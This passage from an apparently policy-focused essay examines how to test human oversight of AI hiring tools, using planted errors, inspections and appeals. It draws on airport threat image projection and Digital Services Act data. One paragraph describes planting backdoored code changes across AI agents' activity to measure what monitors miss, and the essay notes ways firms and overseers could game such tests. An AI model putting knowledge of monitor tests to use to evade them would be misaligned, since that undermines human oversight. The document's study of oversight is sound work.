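For AI, the second penalty would be more useful against bad overrides, since it would make little sense to fine a shop for reading applications by hand. A recruiter who wants to look vigilant might, for example, move a good applicant down the list. If the regulator counted only missed errors, a recruiter could satisfy it by overriding everything.

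Firms can avoid such a penalty by disguising their refusals. A landlord can ignore an applicant, and a bank can cite its "risk appetite". Requiring a specific reason for each refusal would make this harder, though firms would soon learn which reasons regulators accept.

### Inspecting results

*On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) compares two ways to inspect oversight under the AI Act. With a checklist, the inspector confirms that overseers know about their tendency to overtrust the system, that they have been trained, and that a stop button exists. The retail chain could meet all of these requirements before its recruiters had read any applications. With the other method, the inspector observes overseers at work for a set period and measures whether they detect bad outputs, step in when necessary and override correctly.

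The Italian inspections are the best evidence for looking at results, but they concerned reports about customers. An inspector of AI oversight may find too few errors to judge how well people catch them. If the chain's tool misranks 20 applicants in every 1,000, an inspector who rereads 200 applications will find about four errors. If the recruiters caught one of those four, their true catch rate could be between about 1% and 80%.

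A firm can also prepare for an inspection by putting its best recruiters on duty, halving their usual workload, or setting a quota of overrides so that recruiters appear to be checking the rankings. Unannounced inspections would help with the first two. The quota is harder to detect unless the inspector knows which rankings were wrong.

### Planted errors

Airports deal with both the shortage of errors and the uncertainty about which cases are wrong through threat image projection. The system adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, typically in 1% to 4% of bags. The security officer screening the bag presses a button if they suspect a threat. The system then reveals whether the image was a test and records whether the officer caught it. EU rules require extra training for officers whose scores fall below a threshold.

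In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues examined about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items in their bags. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the planted images, a typical difference between screeners, had almost 50% higher odds of finding the real items.

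Screeners found 79% of the real items but a larger share of the planted images, so their scores overstated how often they caught real items. Similarly, recruiters who catch 90% of the errors a firm plants may catch a smaller share of real ones.

A reliable score also takes many tests. Buser and colleagues estimated that a rough comparison between screeners took an average of 125 planted images per person, and that decisions with consequences for an individual took 214. Each of the retail chain's twenty recruiters handles 2,500 applications a year, so planting errors at a rate of 3% would give each of them 75 tests. If the screener numbers held for recruiters, which is only a guess, it would take nearly three years to judge one recruiter fairly. But the chain would have 1,500 tests a year in total, enough to measure the team's catch rate to within about three percentage points. The team's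 rate is also the more useful figure, because Article 26 makes the deployer responsible.

#### Whether planting errors improves detection

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that making targets rarer has raised the rate at which people miss them from 10% to as much as 30–40%. People mostly become less willing to report a target, rather than less able to see it. This may partly explain why Dell'Acqua's recruiters did worse with better AI, since its errors are rarer.

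Planted targets might counteract this by making errors seem more common. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to find a letter T among L-like shapes. In one round they added 50 planted Ts, with feedback, to 250 ordinary displays. The students then found more of the ordinary Ts without raising more false alarms. But when the researchers used two kinds of target, the benefit depended on how often they planted each kind. So a recruiter who gets practice with misjudged career gaps may get no better at spotting misjudged foreign degrees.

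Results were less encouraging in an experiment closer to medical work. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Chen and Howe (2016) simulated breast screening with volunteers and planted enough cases that targets appeared in 44% of images instead of 4%. When the tumours looked realistic, volunteers found more targets but also raised more false alarms. Planting cases had no clear advantage over having two people read each image. There is therefore better evidence for using planted errors to measure oversight than for using them to improve it.

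#### How people could cheat

Planted cases can look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), professional screeners rated 600 test images, and 34% showed a visual flaw or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for threats added to loose items in a tray and 8% for those added to bags. Screeners can also learn to recognise repeated images. Buser and colleagues found that hit rates rose over four years, but they could not tell how much of the rise came from skill and how much from familiarity with the images.

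Recruiters would likewise learn to recognise invented applicants and warn each other, so the chain could use real past applications with the names changed, and replace them often. It would also have to remove the planted applicants before anyone sent invitations, so they did not take places from real people.

Recruiters could score well with little effort by flagging everything. The airport scores counted only hits, because the system did not record false alarms properly. The chain should therefore mix in applications the tool is known to have ranked correctly, and count how many the recruiters wrongly change. Management could also cheat by planting only obvious errors. A regulator could prevent that by supplying some of the test cases without telling the firm which ones they are.

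Where the errors are planted also matters. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) puts the share of AI agents' activity that reaches dedicated human safety review at less than 0.01%. Testing only those reviewers would not show whether errors in the rest are caught. The paper proposes planting flaws, such as a code change containing a backdoor, across all the agents' activity and measuring the share that neither the automated monitors nor the people catch. At the retail chain, this would mean planting errors among all 50,000 applications, not just those the software passes to a recruiter.

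The safety firm Apollo Research has tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's automated monitors with planted failures. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* found no comparable published test of the companies' human reviewers. It also describes a legal precedent for requiring such tests, under which laboratories must analyse samples whose results are known but withheld from them, alongside real patients' samples, or face sanctions.

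### Reasons and appeals

The EU's Digital Services Act uses appeals on a large scale. A platform that removes a post or suspends an account must tell the user how to challenge the decision. The user can complain to the platform, go to court or use an independent dispute body. People who reported illegal content can also appeal if the platform rejected their notice, according to the European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)*. Unlike Colorado's right to review, the law therefore gives a remedy for misses as well as false alarms.

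In the Digital Services Act's first two years, users appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own systems, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). People with a good case are more likely to appeal, so the 30% reversal rate can't be taken as the error rate for all moderation decisions.

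The independent bodies have had more trouble. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers more than 10,200 decisions in the year to March 2026. In 72% of them, the platform did not supply the content, and the centre ruled for the user by default. In the other 28%, the centre could see the content and disagreed with the platform 59% of the time, overturning 52% of the removals and 63% of the decisions to leave content up.

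Such a victory may be worth very little, because the decisions do not bind the platforms. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that in nearly 90% of cases TikTok ended up treating content as another dispute body, User Rights, had recommended. Meta's platforms did so in around 13%. Two of the writers work for User Rights, which has an interest in stronger duties on platforms, but the gap between companies is too large to dismiss for that reason.

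Platforms can thus evade review by withholding the evidence and then ignoring the result. An employer could do the same with a rejected applicant's file unless the reviewer's decision were binding. In 35.8% of User Rights' completed cases, the platform corrected its decision early in the process. This is good for the person who appealed, but a firm could also evade review by conceding every appeal and leaving the faulty rule in place for everyone else. That might cost less than fixing the software if only one in ten of the people it wronged complained.

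Appeals would do more for oversight if firms had to search for similar cases after each reversal. For example, if a reviewer finds that the tool misjudged an applicant's work gap caused by illness, the firm could check other applicants with long gaps. Eder and colleagues suggest that platforms analyse rulings to find faulty policies and automated settings, but they do not measure how often platforms have done so.

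### Information and tests from the provider

Deployers could check better if providers gave them the information they cannot get themselves. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that testing agents thoroughly costs too much for most deployers. A provider can spread that cost over all its customers.

The failed warning in the Commission's hiring and lending experiment suggests that information alone may not change much. A duty to supply test cases, with an answer key for whoever runs the test, seems more useful than a longer list of warnings, because even a small employer could then find out whether its overseers catch errors.

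Providers would have their own reasons to cheat. They could choose test cases that customers find easy, which would make both the tool and its oversight look good. They could also bury a known fault in the instructions. Authorities could limit this by testing the tool themselves and fining providers for faults they knew about but did not clearly disclose. Independent testing would be especially important for agents, because a provider's update can change an agent's behaviour, and a test the customer ran the month before may no longer apply.
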